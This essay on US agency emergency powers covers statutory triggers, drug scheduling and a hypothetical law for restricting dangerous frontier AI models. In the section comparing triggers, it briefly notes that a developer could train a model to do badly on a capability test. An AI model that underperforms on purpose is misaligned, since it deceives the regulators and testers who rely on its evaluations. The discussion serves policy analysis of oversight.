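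### OSHA's emergency standards and the ban on evictions

OSHA had a poor record with emergency standards even before the pandemic. It had issued nine, and opponents challenged six of them in court. According to the Supreme Court, only one of the six was upheld in full.

The last of the nine, in 1983, cut the limit on workers' exposure to asbestos. OSHA estimated that the new limit would save 80 lives over six months. An appeals court found the estimate too uncertain to justify skipping the usual procedure and said OSHA should explain why it was acting now, when it had known for years that asbestos was dangerous. OSHA didn't use the power again until 2021. The case is discouraging for anyone who hopes to treat AI progress as an emergency, because the danger of asbestos was well documented but had no particular starting date.

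The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) went further from its usual work in September 2020, when it banned landlords across the country from evicting many tenants who couldn't pay their rent. It wanted to keep those tenants from spreading COVID by moving into shelters or crowded homes. The CDC relied on a 1944 statute that lets it make rules to stop disease from spreading between states. Congress extended the ban once, by a month, and the CDC then extended it several times on its own.

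In June 2021 the Supreme Court left the CDC's eviction ban in place by five votes to four. Kavanaugh, who cast the deciding vote, thought the CDC had exceeded its power but saw little point in ending a ban that had only a few weeks left. The CDC let it expire and then issued a slightly narrower one on August 3, which the Court ended on August 26. The majority held that the statute's examples of what the CDC may do, such as fumigation and pest extermination, show that Congress had more direct ways of fighting disease in mind.

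Chen and Estreicher's *The New Nondelegation* groups the eviction and OSHA cases as disputes over how far an agency can go under a broadly worded standard.

 

The CDC's ban was also in effect for nearly a year, although a majority of the justices had signaled by June 2021 that it was unlawful. An agency may therefore achieve most of what it wants even if it later loses in court.

### Grounding an airliner and banning short sales

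The FAA and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have used emergency powers within days, and no court stopped them.

On March 10, 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed all 157 people on board. Another had crashed in Indonesia less than five months earlier, killing 189. On March 13 the FAA grounded the model in the United States. Federal law lets the agency issue orders immediately, with or without notice, when it is "of the opinion that an emergency exists" in air safety. In a short finding, the FAA cited new satellite data and evidence from the wreckage suggesting that the two flights had behaved alike, so the crashes might have the same cause.

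The grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA used the emergency order only to stop the flights. In 2020 it put Boeing's required repairs through notice and comment, and then let the aircraft fly again. The same two-step approach would suit AI well, since an agency often knows that it should stop something before it knows what a safe version would look like.

But the FAA was quick only after the second crash. China and the European Union had already grounded the aircraft, and a day before its order the FAA said it had no basis for doing so. In December 2018, after the first crash, its staff had estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The FAA had the power to ground the aircraft that month but didn't think the evidence was strong enough, and a faster legal procedure would not have changed that judgment.

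On September 18, 2008, three days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the SEC used its emergency powers to ban short sales of the shares of 799 financial companies. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less, and many people blamed them for the collapse of bank shares during the financial crisis. The ban ended on October 8. By law, the SEC can issue an emergency order only if there is a major market disturbance, such as sudden and excessive swings in prices, or a substantial threat of one. The order can last up to ten business days at first, and no more than 30 calendar days in total if the SEC extends it.

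The SEC's 2008 ban on short selling financial stocks seems to have done more harm than good. *Shackling Short Sellers* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2013) compared the stocks covered by the ban with similar ones and found that the ban made trading more expensive and prices more volatile. Christopher Cox, then the SEC's chairman, said in December 2008 that he would not do it again. The ban lasted less than three weeks because the statute set a deadline.

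### Who decides whether an emergency exists?

The Energy Department's orders to coal plants led to the clearest recent ruling on this question. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act applies when the Energy Secretary "determines that an emergency exists", as quoted in Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed*. The Secretary can then order temporary connections and the generation that will "best meet the emergency", according to Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026).

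Consumers Energy, a Michigan power company, had planned for years to close its J.H. Campbell coal plant at the end of May 2025. Michigan's regulator and the regional grid operator had approved the plan after finding that new sources would more than replace the plant's output. On May 23, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the plant to stay open. He determined that a shortage of electricity and power plants had created an emergency in parts of the Midwest, according to the Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2025). Three states and several environmental groups sued.

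The government argued that it alone can decide whether an energy emergency exists, Inside Climate News reported. At the May 2026 hearing, the judges asked about a serious shortage that was still some way off, and whether an emergency depends on the need for immediate action, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Debate Energy Emergency Keeping Coal Plants Open* (2026).

On September 11, a three-judge D.C. Circuit panel unanimously ruled against the government in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). Judge Cornelia Pillard called the emergency power "a narrow, last-resort backstop", according to PBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (2026). The Department can use it only when immediate action is necessary and the Department, rather than the states, must take it. The court also objected that the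 Department's reading would invite "frequent federal interventions", according to Howland's *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep* (2026).

The ruling matters for AI because section 202(c) gives officials about as much discretion as any emergency statute does. It expressly lets the Secretary determine whether an emergency exists, yet the court decided for itself what "emergency" means, which is consistent with *Loper Bright*. An official with a similar power over AI could expect courts to defer on whether a model had passed a test, but not on whether passing it was an emergency.

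Courts have so far disagreed about President Trump's temporary tariffs. After *Learning Resources*, he imposed a 10 percent tariff on goods from around the world under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which no President had used for tariffs before. The section allows tariffs of up to 15 percent for 150 days, after which Congress must approve any extension, according to the Associated Press's *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now* (2026).

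Section 122 requires a serious deficit in the country's balance of payments, the record of its economic dealings with the rest of the world. The Court of International Trade ruled against the tariffs. On June 11 the Federal Circuit, an appeals court, let the government keep collecting them during its appeal because it thought the government was likely to win. Around the start of September, two businesses were still arguing in that court that Trump had misapplied the law, according to Law360's *Temporary Tariffs Exceeded Trump's Power, Fed. Circ. Told*.

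The tariffs were due to expire on July 24, before the appeal was over. A short time limit protects the public from a bad decision, but the measure may also end before a court rules on it.

### What the successful uses had in common

Emergency action looks safest when an agency acts in an industry it already regulates, names its targets, keeps the measure short and stays within its traditional subject. The cases support the last condition much better than the other three.

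| Action | Whom it covered | How long it lasted | Agency's traditional subject? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX grounding | Operators of one family of aircraft | 20 months | Yes | No court stopped it |
| Short-selling ban | Traders in 799 companies' shares at first | Under three weeks | Yes | No court stopped it |
| HHS vaccine rule | About 10 million health workers | Until 2023 | Yes | Supreme Court allowed it |
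| OSHA vaccine-or-test rule | About 84 million workers | Blocked after ten weeks | No | Supreme Court blocked it |
| CDC eviction ban | Landlords nationwide | Nearly a year | No | Supreme Court ended it |
| First Campbell order | One power plant | 90 days, then renewals | No, states plan the supply | D.C. Circuit threw it out |
| Section 122 tariffs | Importers of goods from around the world | 150-day limit | Trade, but a new use of the section | Courts divided, appeal pending in September |

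The government lost the case over the first Campbell order, even though the order named a single plant in a heavily regulated industry and ran for 90 days. The HHS rule survived despite covering millions of people and having no early end date. Narrow targets and short deadlines probably help an agency persuade a judge, but they aren't enough when Congress left the subject to someone else.

This pattern rests on only seven well-known cases, and the Supreme Court never reviewed the FAA's grounding or the SEC's ban. Airlines had little reason to challenge the grounding because passengers were afraid of the aircraft. The pattern also depends on how broadly judges describe an agency's subject. The four dissenters in *Biden v. Missouri* thought HHS's business was running insurance programs, which would make its vaccine rule as novel as OSHA's.

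### Which AI emergencies would fit?

Existing law is well suited to an AI-driven attack on the power grid. Since 2015, section 215A of the Federal Power Act has let the President declare a grid security emergency if a cyberattack threatens equipment the grid depends on. The Energy Secretary can then give orders to the owners and operators of that equipment for 15 days at a time. The Secretary could tell utilities to disconnect a compromised system, but could not tell an AI developer to withdraw the model the attackers were using.

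Other agencies could handle similar emergencies in their own industries. If AI trading programs set off a crash, the SEC could suspend trading or restrict the programs for a few weeks. If a warehouse robot's software made it strike workers, OSHA could treat this as a new hazard and issue an emergency standard. The FAA could ground an aircraft whose AI system had failed in flight. In each case the agency would address a particular danger, and AI would be only the cause.

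The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has used such a power against a cyber threat. In May 2021 a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the East Coast. Within three weeks the TSA ordered operators of the most important pipelines to report cyber incidents to the government within 12 hours. Its statute let it issue the order without notice and comment.

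A steady rise in ability is much harder to treat as an emergency. Between April and November 2026, the best models went from beating a weakly defended test network to beating a hardened one. The change was large, but the emergency had no obvious starting day. An agency would have had little evidence in April, but if it waited until November, opponents would ask why it had done nothing since April, as they asked OSHA about asbestos. The D.C. Circuit's demand for immediate, last-resort action adds to the difficulty, because an agency watching a trend usually has time to try something else first.

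An agency can sometimes point to an event within the trend, such as a test result or a developer's announcement that it will release a model next week. If the test shows that the model can break into hospital networks unaided, the agency has both a specific harm and a deadline. *Jifry* supports this argument too, because the court accepted a preventive rule before any of the pilots had done anything. But the argument only explains why the agency can't wait. The agency would still need a statute that covers the release of a model, which is why Commerce turned to export controls in June 2026.

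Some serious AI risks may never produce a single event that an agency could call an emergency. For example, people could gradually lose control of important decisions as companies hand more work to AI systems. Ordinary rulemaking, though slow, suits such risks better than emergency powers do.

### Pretexts and permanent emergencies

Officials can also invent an emergency or refuse to let one end. President Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025, citing growing electricity demand from AI and data centers. The Energy Department then used 90-day orders to keep six power plants open, five of them coal-fired, and renewed every order when it expired, Utility Dive reported. Critics saw another motive for the orders. *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (Danis, 2026) connected them to the administration's separate efforts to revive the coal industry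 and called the result a wasteful subsidy.

The Department replied that its orders had prevented blackouts and probably saved hundreds of lives. Campbell supplied more than 650 megawatts every day during severe winter storms in early 2026. This shows that the plant was useful, but not that there would have been blackouts without it, since its owner had arranged replacements. *The President and the Power Grid*, an essay in the Michigan Law Review, describes the orders as part of a shift of control over the grid from expert agencies to the President.

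The Campbell plant stayed open after its opponents won in court. The September ruling threw out one order, but in November the Department issued its seventh for the plant, according to *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026). The owner's costs had passed $300 million by then. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling* reports that a group of states led by West Virginia has asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling, which the group says limits the Department "at a hard moment for the grid". Each new order contains a new finding, so opponents may have to sue repeatedly while the plant keeps running.

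Well-meant emergency measures can last for years too. The TSA renewed its pipeline orders every year and didn't propose a permanent rule until November 2024, three and a half years after the attack. Few people objected, because the orders were useful, but the companies had to follow requirements that had never gone through notice and comment.

Judges seldom ask whether an official's stated reason is the real one, though the Supreme Court did in 2019, when it rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. A judge can more easily check whether the facts meet the statute's standard. This is harder with AI than with a power plant, because the evidence may be a classified test or a jailbreak that the government won't describe. A President could call a model an emergency to punish its developer, or cite the demand for AI as a reason to set aside rules that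 stood in a favored developer's way.

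## Can a statute set the trigger in advance?

An official who acts in an emergency may have to persuade a judge afterwards that there was one. Congress can narrow that dispute by writing a trigger into the statute, which is a fact or finding that brings a power or duty into effect. Courts have accepted such statutes for more than two hundred years. Under one, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can ban a new drug about a month after announcing that it plans to. A similar law for AI would probably be constitutional, but Congress would have trouble choosing a trigger that still identifies the dangerous models a few years later.

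### Congress decides first, and an official finds the fact later

In what lawyers call contingent legislation, Congress decides now what will happen if a stated fact occurs, and an official later determines whether it has. The leading case, *Field v. Clark* (1892), concerned the Tariff Act of 1890, which let in sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides duty-free. If the President considered an exporting country's duties on American goods "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable", he had to suspend the exemption for that country. Rates set in the Act would then apply, such as three cents a pound on coffee.

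Importers, including the Chicago firm Marshall Field, argued that Congress had given the President its power to make law. The Supreme Court disagreed. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that Congress had made the law when it set the rates and named the event that would bring them into force, and that the President only had to determine that the event had happened. Harlan relied on an 1813 decision about a ban on British goods. The ban had come back into force after President Madison proclaimed that France had stopped interfering with American shipping.

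Two justices objected that deciding whether a foreign tariff is "unreasonable" takes more than finding a fact. Their objection has merit, and it also applies to most triggers Congress has written since. Still, an AI law with a factual trigger could survive even Justice Gorsuch's stricter nondelegation test.

### Temporary drug scheduling

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, covers drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. To add a drug to a schedule permanently, DEA, acting for the Attorney General, must get a scientific evaluation from HHS, weigh eight factors and offer a hearing. HHS can veto the listing.

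Adding a drug to the federal list of controlled substances usually took 6 to 12 months, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Touby v. United States* (1991). Traffickers used that time to sell "designer drugs", which differed slightly from banned drugs in chemical structure but had much the same effect. In 1984 Congress added a faster procedure, 21 U.S.C. § 811(h).

DEA must find that putting the drug in Schedule I is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". It has to consider only three of the eight factors: the drug's history and current pattern of abuse, how widespread and serious the abuse is, and the risk to public health. DEA publishes a notice with its reasons, sends it to HHS and waits 30 days before issuing a temporary order. HHS can comment but can't veto. The order lasts two years, and DEA can extend it by up to one year if it has begun the process of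 scheduling the drug permanently. Nobody can challenge the order directly in court.

"Imminent hazard" calls for judgment, much as "unreasonable" did in 1890. Elsewhere in the same section, Congress left DEA less choice. If a treaty obliges the United States to control a drug, the Attorney General must control it without making the usual findings. Since 2015, DEA has also had a deadline for newly approved medicines that people might abuse. Once the medicine is approved and HHS has recommended controls, DEA has 90 days to impose them by an interim final rule. The rule takes effect immediately, and DEA doesn't have to show good cause for skipping public comment.

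### Why the Supreme Court accepted it

In 1987 the DEA used section 811(h) to temporarily ban a stimulant sold as "Euphoria". While the ban was in force, agents searched the home of Daniel and Lyrissa Touby and found a working drug laboratory. The Toubys appealed their convictions to the Supreme Court, which ruled against them unanimously.

The Toubys argued that Congress must give more guidance than an intelligible principle when breaking a rule is a crime. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor replied that the Court didn't need to decide this, because section 811(h) contained enough limits either way. DEA had to find an imminent hazard, consider three statutory factors, give notice, and make the ordinary Schedule I findings about abuse and medical use. The Toubys also objected that the Attorney General both banned drugs and prosecuted people for making them. O'Connor answered that the separation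 of powers concerns the three branches and doesn't dictate how Congress divides work within one of them.

Finally, they objected to the ban on judicial review. O'Connor thought the ban only postponed a challenge for up to 18 months, until DEA finished the permanent process, and that a defendant could still attack the temporary order at a criminal trial. Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, wrote separately that this chance to attack the order was essential.

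An AI law that copied section 811(h) would be harder to defend here. Congress doubled the drug law's time limits in 2012, so the wait for review can now last three years. Unlike someone running a secret drug laboratory, who has already decided to break the law, an AI company would have to commit a crime to get a court to review the order sooner. An AI law should therefore let the developer sue immediately, perhaps with the order staying in force while the judge decides.

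### A ban on a whole family of drugs

Fentanyl is a painkiller 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine, and chemists can alter its molecule in many ways. DEA at first banned the new versions one by one, which officials compared to a game of whack-a-mole. The agency learned of at least 492 overdose deaths, reported from a limited number of places, while reviewing 17 of these versions, according to a DEA fact sheet.

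DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2017), published on December 29, gave notice that the agency would ban the whole fentanyl family. DEA (2018) issued the order 39 days later, on February 6. It covered any substance not already on a schedule that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of change to the molecule, even if nobody had made it yet. Kemp Chester of the White House drug policy office told the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) that fairly simple changes might produce as many as 4,800 versions.

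The order was due to expire after two years, and DEA could not make it permanent without HHS. In February 2020, DEA asked HHS to evaluate the entire family. Throckmorton (2021), a senior FDA official, told Congress that his agency could not do so because the family was vast, data existed on fewer than 30 of its members, and some of those tested did not activate the receptor through which opioids cause harm.

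Congress instead extended the order ten times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025). On July 16, 2025, the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) permanently placed the whole class in Schedule I, using the same chemical definition. By then, the two-year order had lasted more than seven years. The expiry dates made Congress vote repeatedly, but HHS still had no evaluation of the class.

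### Did the fentanyl order work?

GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) compared police laboratory reports from the two years before the order with those from the two years after it. Reports of fentanyl versions that DEA had not banned by name fell from 7,058 to 787, but GAO didn't try to establish the cause. The later count also excludes 11 versions because DEA had banned them individually shortly before the order. Laboratories reported those 11 another 5,065 times. With them included, reports fell by only about 17 percent.

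China imposed its own ban on the fentanyl family in May 2019. Seizures of these drugs arriving from China fell from 352 in fiscal year 2018 to 10 in the first ten months of fiscal year 2020. Seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669 over the same period, partly because criminal groups had begun making fentanyl there from imported ingredients.

Overdose deaths kept rising after 2018, as Representative Anna Eshoo pointed out at the 2021 hearing. That is weak evidence against the order, because most trafficking involved ordinary fentanyl, which was already a controlled drug. Prosecutors also rarely relied on the order, with GAO finding eight cases by December 2020. The order's main purpose was to discourage chemists from inventing new versions, and it may have done so, but nobody has measured this well.

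Some of them seem to have turned to other drugs. An Australian study, *Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)*, notes that researchers have linked the American and Chinese bans to the spread of opioids outside the fentanyl family, especially nitazenes. The DEA has had to ban nitazenes separately, because a ban defined by chemical structure doesn't cover a drug that has the same effect but a different structure.

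### The harmless substances

Critics say the fentanyl ban also covers harmless substances. The R Street Institute's *When it comes to fentanyl-related substances, testing—not classwide scheduling—could save lives* cites naloxone, which resembles morphine chemically but reverses overdoses. DEA made this kind of mistake in 1985, when it temporarily banned two relatives of fentanyl because of their structure. It lifted the ban a year later after finding no evidence that they had any potential for abuse.

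By March 2021, HHS had evaluated 15 members of the family and found all of them dangerous. These results are weak evidence about the thousands of others, because DEA had chosen the 15 from substances that police laboratories had already found. The 31 versions that DEA had listed by name, and that would otherwise have fallen under the class definition, are better evidence. Five of them, or 16 percent, have accepted medical uses, including remifentanil, which doctors use for pain relief during surgery.

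DEA and HHS disagreed about how to define the family. DEA wanted a definition based on structure alone, so that everyone would know at once whether a new substance was illegal. HHS officials said that also considering the drug's effect would lead to fewer mistakes. Congress had used both structure and effect when it banned a group of synthetic cannabinoids in 2012. A purely structural definition also makes convictions easier, since prosecutors don't have to prove that the substance has any effect. Civil rights groups told GAO that people could go to prison over harmless substances.

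The Biden administration proposed a quick way to remove harmless substances from the list and to shorten the sentences of people convicted over them. The 2025 Act includes neither measure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). Congress did make research easier. A scientist who already has a Schedule I registration can keep working on a newly banned substance while applying for permission, as long as the application arrives within 90 days.

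Before DEA bans a drug, people can die while officials collect evidence. After a mistaken ban, delay in correcting it harms scientists, patients who might have had a new medicine, and defendants. Drug makers with a valuable product could lobby to lift the ban, but if a molecule is untested, perhaps nobody knows it would have been useful.

### What happens if the agency is late?

Congress can also make an agency's failure to act the trigger. It did this in the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984 because it was tired of waiting for EPA to restrict the burial of hazardous waste. The amendments gave EPA deadlines for deciding how companies must treat each group of wastes before burying it. Solvents and dioxins came first, in November 1986, and the last group was due in May 1990. If EPA missed either date, the law would ban all land disposal of that group.

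Lawyers called these clauses hammers. Congress used a softer hammer for two groups with deadlines in between. If EPA was late, companies could still use a landfill that met modern technical standards, as long as they certified that they had no practical alternative.

EPA issued the rule on solvents and dioxins one day before the deadline and finished the last group on time. It covered several hundred wastes in 66 months, about as long as it took on average to issue a single rule on toxic air pollutants. But it left many wastes in the middle groups to the softer hammer. In 1992 the D.C. Circuit also threw out parts of the last rule because EPA had let companies dilute some wastes when the law required more thorough treatment.

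Under the outright ban, delay would have hurt the companies that produced the waste, so they had a reason to want EPA to finish and to supply the information it needed. Opponents of a rule usually gain from delay, so a hammer can change how a whole industry behaves toward its regulator. Under the softer clause, more of the harm from delay fell on the public because some untreated waste still went into the ground.

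Congress shifted the burden of delay differently for new chemicals. Under the *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1976), a company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify EPA 90 days in advance. If EPA did nothing, the company could start production, so the public bore the risk of a slow review. A 2016 amendment requires the company to wait until EPA decides whether the chemical is likely to present an unreasonable risk. EPA has 90 days, which it can extend to 180. If EPA misses the deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the chemical stays off the market.

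GAO reported in 2023 that EPA typically finished fewer than one in ten of these reviews within the 90-day deadline. The refund is a small penalty, and the company can do little except wait or sue. Customers may lose too, because an older, more harmful chemical stays on sale while its replacement is under review. An AI law that worked this way would keep untested models off the market, but it could also leave people using an old model with weak safeguards while a safer one awaited approval.

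### Adding a virus to a list

HHS keeps a list of "select agents", which are germs and toxins that could severely threaten public health. Laboratories must register with the government before they can hold them, and staff must pass security checks. The 2002 law behind the list requires HHS to consider how contagious an agent is, how badly it harms people and whether treatments exist, and to review the list at least every two years.

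On November 17, 2021, HHS added certain laboratory-made hybrid viruses, or chimeras, to its list of select agents. They combine SARS-CoV-2, which causes COVID-19, with parts of the 2003 SARS virus that help it cause disease. HHS feared that such a hybrid might spread as easily as SARS-CoV-2 and kill as often as the 2003 virus. It made the change through an interim final rule that took effect the same day, and it accepted comments for the next two months. Scientists also needed approval before making a new hybrid of this kind.

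Until HHS acted, the public was exposed to the risk of an accident with an unregulated hybrid virus. The rule then required laboratories to comply before HHS had considered their objections. Few laboratories were likely to have such a virus, so the rule inconvenienced hardly anyone, but a rule on a popular AI model would affect millions of users.

Only the last step of the rulemaking was quick, and by then SARS-CoV-2 had been spreading for nearly two years. HHS also had to claim good cause to skip notice and comment. Congress could have let it skip them without claiming good cause, as it did for new medicines. The listing was also narrow. In 2022 scientists at Boston University reported combining an early strain of SARS-CoV-2 with the spike protein of its Omicron variant, and the 2021 rule didn't apply because both parts came from SARS-CoV-2.

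### A temporary power over AI models

Suppose Congress passes a law in early 2027 that copies the drug procedure for AI. The law lets the Commerce Secretary restrict a model for up to two years if the model takes over a hardened test network without human help in at least 20 of 40 attempts. The Secretary must also find that the restriction is necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. A restricted model can't go on general sale, and its developer can't publish its weights. Vetted security companies and safety researchers can still use it.

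The AI law's second condition can't rely on the three factors in the drug law, because they mostly concern past abuse and an unreleased model has no history of abuse. The condition would instead have to depend on what the model can do, how many people could use it and how well likely targets could defend themselves.

The number of attempts matters because test results vary by chance. A model that succeeds 30 percent of the time, well below the threshold, still has about a 15 percent chance of succeeding at least five times in ten attempts, so a test that short would often flag a model that is below the threshold. In 40 attempts, the model's chance of succeeding at least 20 times is below 1 percent. Forty attempts would cost only about $6,700 at the median price that AISI reported for GPT-6.2 Astra.

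Now suppose that Commerce's testing office, CAISI, tests a new model in September 2027.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 13, 2027 | CAISI finishes testing. The model succeeded in 26 of 40 attempts, and the threshold is 20. |
| September 20, 2027 | The Secretary publishes a notice with his reasons. From this day the developer may not publish the weights. |
| October 20, 2027 | The 30 days end, and the Secretary can issue the order. |
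| November 4, 2027 | If the Secretary has not issued an order by now, the developer may publish the weights. |
| October 20, 2029 | The order expires, unless Commerce has begun to make a permanent rule. |
| October 20, 2030 | The order expires even if the permanent rule isn't ready. |

The order could come 37 days after the test result. That is much slower than the export letter, which took Anthropic's models offline in hours, but the developer would know the standard in advance and see the evidence against it.

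The freeze on September 20 has no equivalent in the drug law. A trafficker who hears about a coming ban can sell some extra pills in the next 30 days, but a developer could publish the weights, and no later order could recall the copies. The freeze therefore has to begin with the notice. Because the developer won't yet have had a chance to reply, the law should keep the freeze short. The freeze might also raise First Amendment questions, as any restriction on publishing weights does.

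Three years may not be enough for the permanent rule. If Commerce started in October 2027 and worked as fast as EPA did on fine particles, it would finish in October 2030, just as the order ran out. At the average speed of OSHA's standards, it would finish in July 2035. Congress might then extend the order repeatedly, as it did with fentanyl. Officials would face pressure to let the order lapse if many other models had passed the same test by then, since restricting only one would protect nobody.

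Congress would have to decide whether an order covers one model or a whole class. If it names one model, the developer can change it slightly and release it under a new name, as the makers of designer drugs did. If it covers every model that can pass the test, a small company that has never run the test might break the law without knowing it. A sensible compromise would cover the named model and anything built from it, and let the Secretary add another developer's model as soon as it passes. The 30-day wait would apply each time.

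### Which trigger would work best?

Congress could use something other than a test result. Four possible triggers have different weaknesses.

| Trigger | How could someone game it? | How easy is it to measure? | How easily could a judge review it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer could stay just under the limit or build on another model | Easy with the developer's records, hard without them | Easily, since the limit is a number |
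| Measured capability | The developer could hide an ability, or testers could use an easy test | Fairly hard, and the result depends on the method | Fairly easily, if the statute names the test |
| Reported incident | The company could stay silent or blame the user | Hard, because attacks are difficult to trace to a model | With some difficulty, since the parties would dispute the cause |
| Missed agency deadline | The agency could issue an empty rule, or companies could slow its work | Very easy | Very easily |

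A legal threshold based on training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is like the chemical definition of fentanyl. Both depend on how something is made rather than what it does, so everyone can tell in advance whether a law applies. Both can also cover harmless things and miss dangerous ones. For example, a compute limit would cover a large model that is good only at predicting the weather but miss a small one that is excellent at hacking.

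Measured capability is closer to what Congress would care about, just as HHS preferred a definition that considered a drug's effect. But someone has to design the test, and a developer might train its model to do badly on it, which a drug maker can't do with a drug. Testers who don't know the best way to use the model might also underestimate it. Surprise tests and penalties for deliberate underperformance would help, though it would be hard to prove that a developer meant its model to fail.

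An incident is the most convincing evidence that a model is dangerous, and voters are more likely to support a restriction after one. But the restriction then comes only after the harm. Mark and Scher point out that governments have usually responded to new technology in this way. Congress created the FAA after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They argue that with AI, acting after a disaster may be too late. Incidents would still be useful as a second trigger, for dangers that no one had tested for. A law that relied on companies to report their own incidents would need heavy penalties for failing to report, since a company could lose its product with each report.

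A statute can use a missed deadline as a trigger to push an agency to act, though missing the deadline isn't evidence that a model is dangerous. This works best when a missed deadline would hurt people who have influence over the agency. Suppose a law barred anyone from publishing the weights of a frontier model after January 1, 2029, unless Commerce had issued testing standards. Developers would press Commerce to finish. But an administration that disliked open models could do nothing and get a ban without defending it. One that disliked regulation could publish a single page of vague standards, and opponents would have to persuade a court that these didn't satisfy the law.

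A statute can also combine the triggers. A compute limit could determine which developers have to submit a model for testing, and the test results could determine which models the Secretary may restrict. If the limit covered a model that posed little risk, the developer would only have to pay for a test. The limit would still miss small models, but the statute could also require a test after an incident involving one.

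### Numbers that age and words that don't

A number in a statute is easy to apply, but it goes out of date. President Biden's 2023 order, for example, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, then after three years developers could match a 10^26-operation model with an eighth of the compute, well below the threshold. Meanwhile, as chips became cheaper, more ordinary models would exceed it.

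Tests also become outdated. A law that used either of AISI's two test networks as its trigger would soon cover most frontier models, whether or not defenders had learned to stop the attacks. Congress could make the threshold expire after two years or let an agency update it. An update would normally require notice and comment, and opponents could challenge each new threshold as arbitrary.

Words like "imminent hazard" stay useful longer because officials can apply them to dangers that Congress didn't foresee. The DEA has used the same phrase for designer stimulants, fentanyl and nitazenes. But judges now decide for themselves what such words mean, as the D.C. Circuit did with "emergency" in the Campbell coal plant case. A developer could similarly argue that a hazard isn't "imminent" if its model can break into hospital computer systems but no criminal has yet tried to use it.

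Congress tried leaving such a judgment to juries in the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986. The act treats an unlisted drug as a Schedule I drug if it is meant for human consumption and is "substantially similar" to a banned one in structure and effect, so the law doesn't need updating for each new drug. However, prosecutors have to prove the similarity in every case with expert witnesses, and they told GAO that different juries could reach different answers about the same substance. Makers of a new drug can't be sure whether it is legal until a jury decides. An AI law against releasing any model "substantially similar" to a restricted one would leave developers with the same uncertainty, and they would have far more money than drug makers to spend on litigation.

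## How could Congress write a clear grant of power over AI?

Congress can avoid much of that uncertainty if it names the harm and the remedy in the statute and tells an agency to keep the technical details current. It has done this on a small scale for medical software. Two House bills from July 2026 would go much further and let a cabinet secretary shut down a frontier model within days. Both contain the explicit language that judges look for under the major questions doctrine, though each has gaps that a developer's lawyers could use. Neither had become law by early December.

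### Approving changes in advance

A company that sells a medical device normally has to go back to the FDA before making a change that could affect the device's safety or effectiveness. That requirement suits an artificial hip better than software that the company wants to retrain every few months. The FDA suggested a solution in a 2019 discussion paper, and in December 2022 Congress added it to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act as section 515C.

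Under section 515C, a company can submit with its application a "predetermined change control plan" that describes changes it expects to make later. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA asked makers of AI devices to describe each planned change, explain how they will develop and test it, and assess its benefits and risks.

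Suppose a company sells a program that finds bleeding in brain scans. Its plan is to retrain the program on images from new brands of scanner, test each version on 2,000 scans that weren't used to train it, and release only versions that find at least 95 percent of the bleeds. A version that passes can go to hospitals the same day, but not if it also looks for tumors, because the plan didn't mention them.

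This power would easily survive *Loper Bright*. Congress provided that the Health Secretary, who acts through the FDA, "may approve" a plan, which expressly grants discretion. Congress also required the device to be safe and effective even without the planned changes. If the FDA cleared the device because it resembled an older one, the two must stay substantially equivalent. A judge would decide what those conditions mean, but would defer to the FDA on whether 2,000 scans are enough. The major questions doctrine hardly matters because Congress chose the subject and the remedy, and the FDA has reviewed devices since the 1970s.

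Section 515C saves time because the FDA evaluates a method of testing once, instead of evaluating every new version. An AI statute could similarly let an agency approve a developer's plan for testing and safeguarding a series of models, so that routine updates could go out without delay. This approach fits frontier models less well because their developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, while the company with the brain scan program knows what it is training the program to do. An AI version of section 515C would therefore need a clause that suspends the plan whenever a test reveals a dangerous ability that the plan didn't cover.

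### What the drafters need to settle

A law on frontier models would need more detail than section 515C, because its opponents would have far more money at stake. Each of these drafting choices answers a particular legal risk:

- Congress should let the agency define technical terms by rule and revise them. Otherwise a judge will settle the meaning of a word like "dangerous", and after *Loper Bright* the agency can't change it.
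- It should name the remedies, such as pausing a release, limiting who may use a model, or stopping its use inside the company. An agency that has to infer a power to ban from a power to "regulate" will probably lose under the major questions doctrine.
- It should list the findings that the agency must make, in writing, before it acts. These supply an intelligible principle, and they give a judge something to compare with the evidence.
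- It should specify which decisions need notice and comment and how long the agency has for each. If it doesn't, the agency must claim good cause every time it hurries, and opponents can sue over that alone.
- It should make orders expire unless the agency makes a new finding. The Energy Department has kept the Campbell coal plant open with one 90-day order after another, so the new finding should rest on new evidence.
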